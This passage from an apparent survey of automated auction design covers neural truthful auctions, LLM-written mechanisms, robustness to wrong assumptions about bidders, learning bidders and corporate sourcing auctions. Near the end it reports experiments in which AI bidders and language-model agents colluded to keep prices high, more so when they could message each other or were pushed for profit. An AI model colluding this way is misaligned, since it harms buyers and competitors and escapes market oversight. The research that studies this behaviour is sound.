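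Early versions considered every way of dividing the items, which quickly becomes impractical. Three bidders and ten items give 4¹⁰ allocations, over a million. In *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023) limited the list to at most 1,024 allocations and trained a network, AMenuNet, to choose them and set the weights and boosts. The network receives only public information about bidders and items, never the bids, so the auction is exactly truthful. The training loss is negative revenue.

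With three bidders and ten items, AMenuNet earned revenue of 5.59, compared with 5.54 for RegretNet. Exact truthfulness therefore did not lower revenue relative to RegretNet in this market, and the 5.59 does not need to be adjusted down for strategic bidding.

A family of truthful auctions can still include bad ones, and training may return one of them. With five bidders and five items, an earlier method that learned the allocations, weights and boosts directly produced an auction that earned 2.85, while VCG earned 3.33. VCG is also an affine maximizer, but only when the list of possible allocations includes all 7,776 ways of dividing the items.

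Duan and colleagues cite a theorem that every dominant-strategy truthful auction for several items is almost an affine maximizer, "with some qualifications". Those qualifications matter for revenue. An affine maximizer fixes its boosts before it sees the bids, so it cannot, for example, freely change the reserve price for one item in response to a rival's bid for another.

### Keeping separate menus compatible

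*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) returned to giving each bidder a separate menu. Its network generates each bidder's menu from the other bidders' bids, so bidders still cannot influence their own menus. Any dominant-strategy truthful auction can be described this way. In a second-price auction, for instance, each bidder's menu has two options: get nothing and pay nothing, or get the item and pay the highest rival bid.

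The difficulty is ensuring that the bidders' choices never allocate the same item twice. Training penalizes such clashes but leaves a few, just as RegretNet's training penalizes regret but leaves some. GemNet removes the remaining clashes after training by changing prices.

Suppose Ann picks item 1. Bob values item 1 at 0.5 and item 2 at 0.6, and his menu offers item 2 for 0.4 or both items for 0.7. He would choose both, for a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.2, so both bidders would claim item 1. Raising the price of the bundle to just above 0.9 resolves this conflict, because Bob would then prefer item 2 alone. Cutting Bob's share of item 1 instead would not be safe, because Ann's menu depends on Bob's bid and he might gain by lying to steer her toward a different item.

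The price change must therefore work for every value Bob could report while Ann's bid stays the same. An integer program finds the smallest price changes that work on a grid of Bob's possible values. A solution always exists, because high enough prices make Bob choose nothing. To cover values between grid points, the program requires the utility of Bob's chosen row to exceed that of every other row by more than utilities can shift before the next grid point.

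With two bidders, two items and 100 × 100 grid points per bidder, the plain method would need 10,000 integer programs averaging 2.7 hours each, which would take about three years if run one after another. Because the trained menus rarely conflict, Wang and colleagues were able to use only 3,527 programs, averaging about one second each.

The table compares revenue in markets where all values are uniform between 0 and 1. The first four rows come from GemNet's tests and the last from AMenuNet's.

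| Bidders × items | VCG | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | Best approximately truthful network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2 × 5 | 1.667 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.31 | 2.437 |
| 3 × 3 | 1.499 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |
| 3 × 5 | 2.500 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 |
| 3 × 10 | 5.00 | 5.31 | 5.59 | not tested | 5.92 |

With two bidders and two items, GemNet's revenue is within 2 percent of 0.892, the upper limit that Jiang and colleagues proved for truthful auctions, so no truthful auction can earn much more in that setting. The networks in the last column look better mainly because their revenue is calculated as if bidders told the truth even when they could gain by lying.

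GemNet's result for three bidders and five items should be treated with caution. Running that auction twice, on two separate sets of five items, would be a truthful way to sell ten items for 6.25, which is more than any of the networks above earned with three bidders and ten items, including RegretFormer, which earned 6.18. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, so the price adjustment is much harder in this market than in the one with two bidders and two items.

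A test with a known answer gives stronger evidence. Yao had found the optimal auction for two items when each bidder values each item at one of two amounts. With two bidders and values of 3 (probability 0.3) or 4 (probability 0.7), the best truthful auction earns 7.4774. GemNet matched this to four decimal places, while AMenuNet earned 7.07. The paper reports 5.46 for separate Myerson auctions and 6.98 for VCG. The 5.46 cannot be right, because Myerson's auction is the best way to sell each item separately. His formula gives 7.40, so GemNet's advantage over the older method is about 1 percent.

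Mertzanidis and Terzoglou have since extended Yao's formulas to any number of items, to bidders who differ, and to two items that differ. Their optimal auctions need only be Bayesian truthful, so the revenue from these auctions is an upper limit for networks like GemNet, which must meet the stricter dominant-strategy standard.

GemNet still excludes some bidders because it assumes that a bundle is worth either the sum of its items' values or the value of its best item. A bidder who has no use for either of two adjacent radio licenses without the other cannot report this, so truthful reporting gives that bidder little protection. Kong and colleagues cite recent work that extends truthful menus to much larger sets of bundles.

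### Certifying a trained network

A designer can also train a rule without restricting it in advance, then check whether bidders could gain by lying. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, adapted a method for proving that small changes to an image cannot fool an image classifier. Like Guo's check of rebate rules, their method uses an integer program that exactly represents a network built from on-off pieces. Solving the program finds the bidder's most profitable lie.

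RegretNet did not fit this format, so Curry and colleagues replaced the function that turns scores into allocation probabilities. They also had to deal with the payment, which multiplies a fraction by the value of the allocation. Keeping that product made the truthfulness check slow. Their faster version dropped the product and replaced the guarantee of individual rationality, that no bidder pays more than their outcome is worth to them, with a penalty for violating it. Bidders then overpaid slightly in about 5 percent of cases.

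Each calculation gives the exact regret of one bidder for one set of valuations. With two bidders and two items, a calculation took between 2 and 17 seconds on average, depending on the network. With two bidders and three items, it took 161 seconds. The largest market had three bidders and three items. Ordinary gradient search typically found only 60 to 80 percent of the true regret. In one network, the exact average regret was 0.014, compared with an estimate of 0.009, and a few sets of valuations had regret of around 0.1.

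These certificates replace an unreliable measurement at each tested point with an exact one, but they do not prove that an auction is truthful. The average still comes from a sample, and a large incentive to lie could remain between the tested points. Guo's rebate rules came with a stronger guarantee because the integer program searched all valuations at once, though only for tiny networks. An and Du still describe verification as challenging in 2026, because truthfulness must hold across the whole continuous range of valuations. Much of the later work has taken other approaches, such as Jiang and colleagues' upper limits on revenue.

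### Mechanisms written as code

In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, a language model writes the rule as a short program. The system shows the model some earlier programs from a pool, asks for a new one and scores it. Human-written code repairs every rule to make it truthful before scoring it, so the model does not have to get truthfulness right.

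For one item, the model writes only the allocation rule. An allocation rule has truthful payments if raising a winning bid never makes it lose, and the winner must then pay the lowest bid that would have won. The repair sets the price by lowering the winner's bid from 1 in tiny steps and stopping when that bidder would lose. If the actual bid is below the price, nobody gets the item.

Suppose a flawed rule gives a bidder the item for bids between 0.4 and 0.6 and for bids above 0.8, but not for bids in between. The repair sets the price at 0.8. A bidder who reports 0.5 now gets nothing, while one who reports 0.9 wins and pays 0.8. The price depends only on the rivals' bids, so the bidder again faces a menu with two rows. Every sale that the repair cancels lowers the rule's score, which moves the search toward rules that need little repair, without a penalty weight.

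Rebates need a different repair. If they exceed the money collected, the program has to cut them, but the size of the cut could depend on a bidder's own bid and so reward lying. The program therefore reduces each bidder's rebate by the largest cut that any bid of theirs could have caused. With four bidders and two identical items, VCG collects 0.8 on average. A rule designed by hand returned 0.49 of this, the best program the language model wrote returned 0.58, a neural network returned 0.63, and a program written to imitate the network returned 0.59.

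In a single-item test, GPT-3.5-Turbo started from a trivial rule and arrived at Myerson's priority score after about 200 attempts. Stronger models produced the formula in one or two attempts and cited Myerson to explain it, so they were recalling it. All of these models are now old, so the results probably understate what the method can do today.

Readable code makes the goal easier to inspect. In one program from a two-bidder auction, a line sets a reserve price of 0.5, so a reader can see that the seller keeps the item when both bids are lower. In a neural network, the same reserve price would be spread over thousands of numbers. But a reader has to check the program's repair as well as the program, because both determine the final rule, and the repair may refuse a sale that the program would have allowed.

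### Auctions that expect bidders to shade

The revelation principle usually lets a designer consider only truthful rules, but many real auctions are not truthful. Google switched to first-price auctions for selling ads in 2019, citing the transparency of the simpler format, according to *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025). In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so bidders bid less than the item is worth to them.

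To optimize such an auction, the program has to predict how bidding will change with the rule. Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Without a reserve price, each bids half their value in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by bidding differently. With a reserve of 1/2, a bidder with value 0.8 would raise their bid from 0.40 to about 0.56, and expected revenue would rise from 0.333 to 0.417. An optimizer that treated bids as fixed would instead predict no sales.

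*First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for designing non-truthful auctions. One neural network allocates the items, others represent the bidders, and winners pay their own bids. The program first lets the simulated bidders adjust until they reach an equilibrium. It then solves a slightly altered game in which the bidders also have a tiny stake in the seller's revenue. Comparing the two equilibria shows how to change the auction, and takes far less computation than working out how every bidder's strategy affects every other's.

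*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) had earlier used a trained network to compute the equilibrium. According to Ho and colleagues, that method handled only two players with at most 16 possible actions each, whereas bidders in their own work can bid any amount.

| Market with two bidders | Learned pay-your-bid auction | Truthful benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One item, same range of values | 0.404 | 0.417 (optimal) |
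| One item, different ranges | 0.435 | 0.453 (optimal) |
| Two items | 0.842 | 0.878 (GemNet) |

The learned auctions earn 3 to 4 percent less than the benchmarks. In the first market, a first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 would earn the full benchmark revenue of 0.417, so the shortfall there comes from the optimization rather than the payment format. Ho and colleagues gave up truthfulness to get a payment rule that bidders can easily understand, and they do not claim that this raises revenue. But a losing bidder still has to trust a neural network's decision about who wins.

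The revenue figures also depend on bidders playing the predicted equilibrium. The main convergence proof assumes there is exactly one equilibrium, while real auctions may have several or none. In practice the program starts from an ordinary first-price auction and follows one equilibrium as the rule changes in small steps. Real bidders could settle on a different one, or fail to work out their best bids. Curry and colleagues point to school admissions in Boston, where some parents knew how to gain by misreporting their preferences and others did not. The city replaced the system with a truthful one to make admissions fairer.

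### What truthfulness leaves to the objective

Every menu for a single bidder is exactly truthful, including one that gives away every item for free. The table compares four menus in the market with two items and uniform values.

| Menu | Revenue | Bidder's utility | Total value | Chance that the bidder gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything free | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each item at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1/4 |
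| Only the bundle, at 0.816 | 0.544 | 0.274 | 0.819 | 1/3 |
| Highest revenue | 0.549 | 0.255 | 0.804 | 1/3 |

Replacing separate prices with a single bundle price helps both sides on average. Switching from the bundle price to the menu with the highest revenue raises the seller's revenue by another 0.005 but leaves the bidder 0.019 worse off. An optimizer that maximizes revenue will always make this second change, and a regret of zero does not show whether it has.

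An exactly truthful auction can still favor one bidder. Suppose an affine maximizer adds a boost of 0.5 to the outcome in which Ann gets the item. If Ann values the item at 0.3 and Bob values it at 0.7, Ann wins and pays 0.2. Neither could have gained by lying and neither loses by taking part, but the item goes to someone who values it less than half as much as Bob does. The auction would pass a test for truthfulness whether the boost was a deliberate subsidy for small firms or a mistake in training.

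The repairs that guarantee truthfulness also leave participants with less. GemNet's fastest version only raises prices, the repair for single-item rules cancels sales, and the repair for rebates withholds money from bidders. When the score counts only revenue, the search is not penalized for using a repair that costs the seller nothing.

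## Wrong assumptions about bidders

When an objective averages over assumed bidders, those bidders are part of the objective, so a mistake about them can change which rule is chosen as much as a wrong weight can.

Suppose a seller names a price to one buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and h. A price p earns p(1 − p/h) on average, which is highest at p = h/2. A seller who believes that h is 1 charges 0.5 and expects to earn 0.25. If h is really 0.6, the buyer accepts with probability 1/6, and the seller earns 0.083 on average. A price of 0.3 would have earned 0.15.

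The opposite mistake loses less revenue. A seller who believes that h is 0.6 when it is 1 charges 0.3 and earns 0.21 instead of 0.25, a loss of 16 percent rather than 44 percent. If both values are equally likely, the best price is 0.375, which earns 0.141 when h is 0.6 and 0.234 when h is 1. An optimizer can find this price only if the designer enters both possibilities.

A fixed price stays truthful even if the seller has wrong assumptions about buyers, but an auction network trained for low regret may not. An and Du warn that such a network's incentive guarantees hold only for the distribution of bidders it was trained on and can fail when bidders change. Designs for non-truthful auctions depend on bidders playing an equilibrium, and *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* also assumes bidders are interchangeable.

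### Bets on correlated values

Bidders' values are often related, for instance when several companies estimate how much oil lies under the same site. Crémer and McLean proved in 1985 that a seller can then usually collect the item's entire value, on average, by attaching a bet to the sale.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The best fixed price earns 1 on average. The seller also sees a signal, such as another bidder's report, which is low or high and matches the buyer's value 80 percent of the time. The buyer reports a value and gets the item either way, paying 2 after a report of 2. After a report of 1, the buyer pays 2/3 if the signal is low and 7/3 if it is high.

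A buyer with value 1 usually sees a low signal and pays 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 7/3 = 1 on average. A buyer with value 2 who reports 1 usually sees a high signal and pays 2 on average, so lying gains nothing. The seller earns 1.5, the item's full expected value. Myerson's auction with the fee of 30 worked the same way, and its revenue of 70 was also the item's full expected value.

The table shows what happens if the seller keeps these payments but has misjudged how often the signal matches.

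| True share of matches | Average payment, value 1, truthful | Average payment, value 2, reporting 1 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.083 | 1.917 | 0.958 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 85% | 0.917 | 2.083 | 1.458 |

At 75 percent, the buyer with value 1 expects a loss and stays away, while the buyer with value 2 gains by lying. Revenue drops below what a fixed price of 1 would earn. The optimizer left no margin against this drop because any slack in the constraints would have reduced revenue.

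In *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo write the seller's problem as a linear program. The seller can collect the full surplus if the signal distributions for the bidder's possible values are linearly independent. Randomly chosen probabilities satisfy this condition with probability one. An optimizer working from estimated probabilities will therefore nearly always find a bet on the signal, even when the correlation between value and signal is only noise in the sample.

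Suppose the signal is unrelated to the buyer's value, but the two match in 51 percent of a sample of 1,000 past sales, which could easily occur by chance. The program now pays 23.5 to a buyer who reports 1 if the signal is low, and charges that buyer 26.5 if it is high. The two signals are actually equally likely, so the buyer's average payment is 1.5. Buyers with value 1 therefore stay away, buyers with value 2 report 1, and the seller earns 0.75 on average.

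Albert and colleagues tested how revenue changes when several values share the same distribution of signals. The signal then identifies only a group of values, and the best the seller can do is set a fixed price for each group. In simulations with 50 possible values, revenue fell quickly as the groups grew, approaching about 55 percent of the full value, the amount earned by a single reserve price that ignored the signal. The simulated seller knew the new distribution exactly, so a seller working from estimates would do worse. Albert and colleagues think this helps explain why sellers rarely, if ever, use the Crémer-McLean mechanism.

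Critics of full surplus extraction usually blame its assumptions. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists three: bidders care only about their average gain, the seller knows the distribution of bidders' values exactly, and so do the bidders. According to *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018), a seller who is unsure of bidders' beliefs can still collect the full surplus if the sets of beliefs that go with different values are far enough apart.

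A margin of safety can cost little revenue. In the example, a seller who estimates 80 percent matches could design for 75 percent, charging a buyer who reports 1 either 0.5 or 2.5. The seller then earns 1.5 if the true share is 75 percent and 1.45 if it is 80 percent. In *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms*, Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017) found in experiments that mechanisms computed from an imprecise estimate can still do significantly better than traditional ones. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) shows that, for small margins, the extra cost of covering distributions near the estimate is roughly proportional to the margin. It proposes starting with a wide margin and narrowing it as data arrive.

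### Designing for the worst case

A stricter answer is Wilson's principle, named after the economist Robert Wilson, that a mechanism should not rely on detailed knowledge of its participants. A second-price auction without a reserve price satisfies it. A seller who knows a few facts about bidders can instead consider every distribution of their values that fits those facts, and choose the mechanism with the highest worst-case average revenue.

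These designs can be fragile too. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) describes a seller who knows only the median of a buyer's possible values. Suppose the median is 10. At least half of all buyers would accept a price of 10, so that price guarantees the seller an average of at least 5 per buyer, and no other mechanism guarantees as much. But if every buyer's value is actually 9.99, nobody buys, although a price of 9.90 would have sold to everyone.

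Ball and Kattwinkel found the same weakness in several well-known worst-case designs, including some for delegation and for motivating workers. The worst distribution often puts all its weight on a few exact values, and the best mechanism is tailored to those values, which makes it "simple but fragile". Planning for any median of 9.90 or more would only move the sudden drop to 9.90. They propose adding every distribution within a chosen distance of the original set, with distance measured so that shifting a value from 9.99 to 10 is a small change. The best mechanism's guarantee for this larger set weakens only gradually for distributions outside that set.

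Algorithms that use predictions have a related problem. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods with one guarantee for perfect predictions and another for arbitrarily bad ones. It notes that even the best possible pair of guarantees does not necessarily control how a method performs when the prediction is slightly wrong.

### Setting tomorrow's reserve from today's bids

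Sellers who distrust assumptions about bidders can use data instead, most obviously past bids. However, truthful bidding is optimal in a second-price auction only when a bid does not affect the rules of later auctions.

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) describes a seller who offers one item a day at a posted price. The first price is 0.5, and each later price is the one that would have earned the most from the bids so far. A bidder who values the item below today's price won't win it anyway, so they lose nothing by bidding even lower to bring future prices down. A bidder who values the item above today's price can bid exactly that price, rather than their true value, and still win. The price may drift toward zero while still looking optimal given the recorded bids.

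Huang and colleagues discourage lying by occasionally choosing the price at random. If this happens with probability ε and the random price is uniform on [0, 1], a bidder who understates their value by d loses εd²/2 on average in the current auction. They also limit how much any single bid can affect later prices, using a technique from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing any one person's data. If a lie can gain at most g in future auctions, no bidder has reason to lie by more than √(2g/ε). With ε = 0.05 and g = 0.0001, that is about 0.06, so the bids are still not truthful but are close enough to the bidders' real values to learn from.

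This works only if bidders discount future gains enough or each takes part in a small share of the auctions. No method can guarantee useful results against one patient bidder who takes part every day. Learning is also slow. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Huang and colleagues' method needs about 10,000 days to reduce the average daily loss to 0.1, and 100 million to reduce it to 0.01.

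A seller can limit a bidder's influence more simply by pooling the bids of many bidders, so that each has little effect, or by setting each bidder's reserve only from the bids of others. The second method stops bidders from lowering their own reserve, but a bidder could still bid high today to raise the reserve that rivals face tomorrow. If bidders are impatient, it also helps to wait before using their bids to set reserves. To a bidder who discounts the future by 1 percent a day, a gain in 100 days is worth only 37 percent as much as the same gain today.

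Strategic bidders sometimes bid above their value. *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018) proposes a strategy in which a bidder does this when its value is low, so that the seller sets a lower reserve. Suppose a lone bidder's value v is uniform on [0, 1]. Truthful bids would lead the seller to set a reserve of 0.5, which earns the seller 0.25 and the bidder 0.125. The bidder can instead bid 0.25/(1 − v) whenever v is below 0.5, and bid truthfully above that. Every reserve between 0.25 and 0.5 now seems to earn the seller 0.25, and the bidder can make 0.25 look best by slightly raising its lowest bids. The bidder then always wins and pays about 0.25. The seller's revenue hardly changes, while the bidder's utility doubles.

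If all bidders use such strategies, they can recover all the money they lose to reserve prices. The paper concludes that revenue-maximizing auctions may not raise more revenue from strategic bidders, and that they make simple auctions opaque and possibly wasteful.

### What past reserves hide

Even truthful bidders do not bid when they value the item below the reserve, so more auctions at the same reserve cannot show how far below it their values are. Suppose half of a seller's potential bidders did not bid at a reserve of 0.5, while the values of the rest were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If those who did not bid valued the item at 0.45, lowering the price for a single buyer from 0.5 to 0.45 would raise expected revenue from 0.25 to 0.45. If they valued it at zero, the same cut would reduce expected revenue to 0.225.

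*Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (Marla, Xu and Zhou, 2026) studies when censored bids are enough to find the best reserve price. It assumes that as the price rises, a further small increase drives away a growing share of the remaining buyers. This rules out many unusual cases, but some ambiguity remains. In one example with an old reserve of 1, two distributions of buyers' values produce identical records, yet the best reserve is 2/3 for one and 1/2 for the other.

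When the records don't determine the best reserve, Marla and colleagues choose the one with the smallest worst-case loss. This reserve depends on the share of silent bidders and on how fast demand falls just above the old reserve. It is always lower than the old reserve.

The usual alternative is to fit a standard family of distributions to the visible bids. The wrong family can match every visible bid and still get the hidden ones wrong, and a larger sample doesn't remove the error. In tests on eBay auctions of Palm Pilots, early handheld computers, the cautious rule beat every fitted family at two of three reserves. In another test, it beat the common Weibull family at seven of the eight most frequent opening bids, but at as few as four under other estimates of how many bidders had stayed silent. Reusing the opening bid as the reserve lost up to 54 percent of the best possible revenue.

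### Sellers who exploit learning bidders

Many bidders now use bidding programs that learn from experience. A common kind is the no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best fixed strategy. "Regret" here means how much better the best fixed strategy would have done than the past bids, not the gain from misreporting that auction designers measure.

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, showed how a seller can exploit buyers who use many no-regret learning algorithms. The vulnerable algorithms almost always choose the bid with the highest total gain so far. For example, suppose a buyer values the item at 1/4 with probability 1/2, at 1/2 with probability 1/4, and at 1 with probability 1/4. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per auction. Instead, the seller gives the item away to anyone who bids 1 during the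 first half of the auctions, then charges 1 for it during the second half.

The program learns separately for each value. With value 1, it keeps buying throughout. With value 1/2, it gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second, so bidding 1 looks worthwhile until the end. With value 1/4, its losses cancel its early gains two thirds of the way through, and it stops buying.

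| Seller's strategy | Average revenue per auction |
|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/4 | 0.250 |
| Reserve of 1/2 for the first third, then 1/4; winners pay their bid | 0.292 |
| Free for the first half, then a price of 1 | 0.333 |
| Several carefully timed offers of the same kind | almost 0.5 |

The last row is the item's whole expected value, so the buyer gains almost nothing. The method in the second row works even on bidders who never bid above their value. When the item is worth 1 to the bidder, the program keeps bidding 1/2 after the reserve has dropped to 1/4, because its past gains still favor the higher bid. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the last row's result to several bidders.

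An optimizer that designs auctions to maximize revenue from simulated learning bidders could find one of these strategies. The revenue would then come from a flaw in the bidding programs, and would disappear if bidders switched to better ones.

Braverman and colleagues also designed an algorithm that resists this exploitation. The exploited program with value 1/2 ended with nothing, but it would have kept two thirds of its early gains if it had quit when the program with value 1/4 did. The resistant algorithm therefore also compares its results with what it would have earned by bidding as if its value were lower. When a bidder can't gain this way, whatever its value, its bids satisfy roughly the same constraints as bids in a truthful auction, and the seller can earn no more than Myerson's optimal revenue.

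*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, January 2026) showed that any no-regret algorithm can provide this protection if it describes a bidder's strategy by how often the bidder makes each possible bid, with higher bids always assigned to higher values. After every auction, the program calculates how a small change in each frequency would have affected the bidder's utility, and passes these numbers to the algorithm.

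If all bidders do this, the seller's average revenue exceeds Myerson's by an amount that shrinks toward zero. With a million auctions, 100 possible bids and values up to 1, the excess is around 0.002 per bidder and auction, ignoring constants. This holds even if the seller changes the format every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero never costs anything.

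Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, independently found a similar result for a single bidder in first-price auctions. Their method also works when the bidder has to estimate how its own values are distributed. They proved that ordinary low regret isn't enough. In their example, the bidder does better than any fixed strategy would have, yet the seller earns more than Myerson's revenue by an amount that grows with every auction. None of these methods protects bidders from an ordinary revenue-maximizing reserve.

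### Lies that take more than one bidder

A test that changes one bidder's report at a time cannot detect lies that need several bidders. Suppose a VCG auction sells two items. Ann values the pair at 10 and has no use for a single item, while Bob values each item at 3. If both bid truthfully, Ann wins and pays 6. Bob could outbid her, but he would pay 10 for items worth 6 to him.

Now suppose Bob registers under two names, and each bids 10 for a different item. For each name, the other bidders' total reported value is 10 whether or not that name takes part, so Bob wins both items for free. Revenue falls from 6 to zero, and total value falls from 10 to 6. Two separate bidders who each wanted one item could do the same by agreement. VCG has zero regret even though both schemes are possible.

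Bidders may also see more than the designer assumed. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) studies auctions in which some bidders can see others' bids before making their own, as happens on some blockchain exchanges. In a first-price auction, a bidder with value 0.8 might sensibly bid 0.4. A rival with value 0.5 who sees this can bid 0.41 and win, so the item goes to the bidder who values it less. A second-price auction doesn't have this problem, because truthful bidding is best whatever the others bid. A descending auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts, can also be safe if only one bidder acts at each step.

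Recent experiments suggest that AI bidders can reach collusive outcomes without being told to. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), learning programs bid in simulated electricity markets. They learned to keep their earnings above the competitive level, especially when the grid could not carry enough power. The paper calls its results an "alarm bell" but not conclusive.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put language models in a market where buyers and sellers continually made offers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but pressure from an authority figure to make more profit made it start sooner and become stronger. The models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

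However, high prices do not prove that a cartel exists. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel depends on its members punishing anyone who undercuts the others. They copied a running market, forced one program in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. They studied pricing and trading games rather than auctions, but researchers could run the same test on bidders.

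A small language model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to charge about the monopoly price, but it never punished a price cut. The same model trained against a rival that undercut it learned to match the cuts. When each version played against a copy of itself, both could earn nearly full cartel profits, but only the second could enforce them, and it did so in just four of nine training runs. In the trading game, a pair of models earned as much as a cartel would, yet neither reacted when Tran and Yu forced the other to trade more aggressively. Each had learned to order an amount equal to the asset's value, and would do the same without a rival. Making it harder for cartel members to detect cheating, a standard defense against collusion, would not change how much the models order.

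## Sourcing auctions in practice

Companies have used optimization software to choose suppliers since the 1990s. A large company that needs trucking, packaging or chemicals for the coming year often invites suppliers to bid, and the software finds the cheapest combination of offers that meets the company's requirements. Buyers call this sourcing. The software chooses the winners but doesn't change the auction format. People write the objective, and they often rewrite it after seeing the bids.

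### From offers to contracts

In early online sourcing auctions, the buyer grouped its purchases into lots and gave each lot to the lowest bidder. Tuomas Sandholm, who helped to develop automated mechanism design, founded CombineNet in 2000 to offer a more flexible format. He gives two reasons for this in his chapter in *The Handbook of Market Design*, edited by Roth, Vulkan and Neeman. Suppliers could not indicate in their bids that some lots were cheaper to serve together. Buyers could not enter their own requirements, so the savings shown in the auction did not materialize when a company tried to implement the result.

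Trucking is an example of the suppliers' problem. Suppose driving a truck from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles costs $3,000 and driving it back costs another $3,000, loaded or empty. A carrier that wins only the outbound job must earn $6,000 from it to break even, but needs only $3,000 from each direction if it wins both. If each direction is a separate lot, a carrier that bids below $6,000 for the outbound job will lose money if it doesn't win the return job, but a bid of $6,000 will probably be too high to win. A package bid of $6,000 for both directions removes that risk.

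Suppliers bidding through CombineNet could also offer volume discounts, cap the amount they would deliver, or propose cheaper materials. The buyer added business rules, which *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) defines as constraints or adjustments on the choice of winning bids. A buyer might allow at most five winners, cap each supplier at 40 percent of the volume, or favor firms it already works with. Some of these rules represent goals that are not part of any bid. *Combinatorial and Quantity-Discount Procurement Auctions Benefit Mars, Incorporated and Its Suppliers*, which describes the auction site that the food company Mars built with IBM, treats lasting relationships with suppliers as at least as important as price.

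Choosing the best set of offers under these rules is the winner determination problem. Let xⱼ be 1 if the buyer accepts offer j and 0 if not, and let pⱼ be its price. The solver minimizes

Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ

subject to the accepted offers covering everything the buyer needs. To allow at most five winners, the program adds a variable yₛ for each supplier s, which is also 0 or 1. It requires xⱼ ≤ yₛ for every offer j from that supplier, and Σₛ yₛ ≤ 5. An adjustment changes the price that the solver compares. With a 5 percent preference for current suppliers, the solver treats a current supplier's bid of 104 as 98.8 and picks it over a newcomer's bid of 100, although the buyer still pays 104.

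Finding the best allocation is NP-complete, but real cases can usually be solved quickly. According to Sandholm's chapter, CombineNet's solver had a median solving time of under a second and an average of 20 seconds, though a few cases took days. The company used machine learning to predict which solver settings would work best on a given case, not to design the mechanism. People chose the payment rule and the business rules, and the solver found the best allocation under them.

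Fast solving allowed a practice called scenario navigation, in which the buyer changes the rules after the bids arrive and solves again. Procter & Gamble did this when it bought cardboard displays for shops. Forty suppliers took part. Some offered finished displays, while others offered only materials, printing or assembly, and the solver combined these partial bids into complete displays. Suppliers could also suggest changes, such as printing in three colors instead of four. The company had to decide whether to accept a plainer display, because a solver that compares only prices would always take the cheaper one.

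### Savings against what?

In the two and a half years to March 2005, Procter & Gamble bought over $3 billion of goods and services this way. *Changing the Game in Strategic Sourcing at Procter & Gamble* (Sandholm, Levine and colleagues, 2006) reports "recommended savings" of $294.8 million, or 9.6 percent. Four of its seven authors worked for CombineNet and three for Procter & Gamble. *Expressiveness in mechanisms and its relation to efficiency* (Sandholm, 2008) gives CombineNet's total as over 500 auctions and over $5 billion in savings. *Online Appendix B* to the published survey (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2024) lists similar figures for other companies.

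| Buyer or software company | Purchases | Reported savings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble, to March 2005 | over $3 billion | $295 million | 9.6% |
| CombineNet, all customers, to August 2008 | over $40 billion | over $5 billion | about 12% |
| Sears Logistics, first six auctions | $587 million | $85 million | 14% |
| Logistics.com, truckload contracts, 1988–2002 | over $8 billion | over $500 million | about 6% |
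| Motorola, to 2003 | over $16 billion | $600 million | about 4% |

The saving reported for a sourcing auction depends on the price used for comparison. For Procter & Gamble's displays, that was the previous year's price. Suppose a company paid 100 last year, market prices have since fallen by 6 percent, and the auction brings a price of 90. The reported saving is 10 percent, but the company would have paid only 94 by renewing at market prices. If market prices had risen by 6 percent instead, the reported saving would understate the auction's effect.

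Measuring the software's effect by comparing results with last year's also counts the effects of everything else that changed. For example, Procter & Gamble invited new suppliers to the display auction, and they might have improved the results of a much simpler auction too.

The word "recommended" presumably refers to the award that the optimizer proposed, and a company realizes those savings only if it buys accordingly. In the display auction, the savings shrank once Procter & Gamble applied its own rules, and the company could carry out only the award with the smaller savings. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues cite a study of trucking auctions up to 2002, which found that many shippers awarded packages of routes but then didn't send the loads that way because they lacked the technology to coordinate them.

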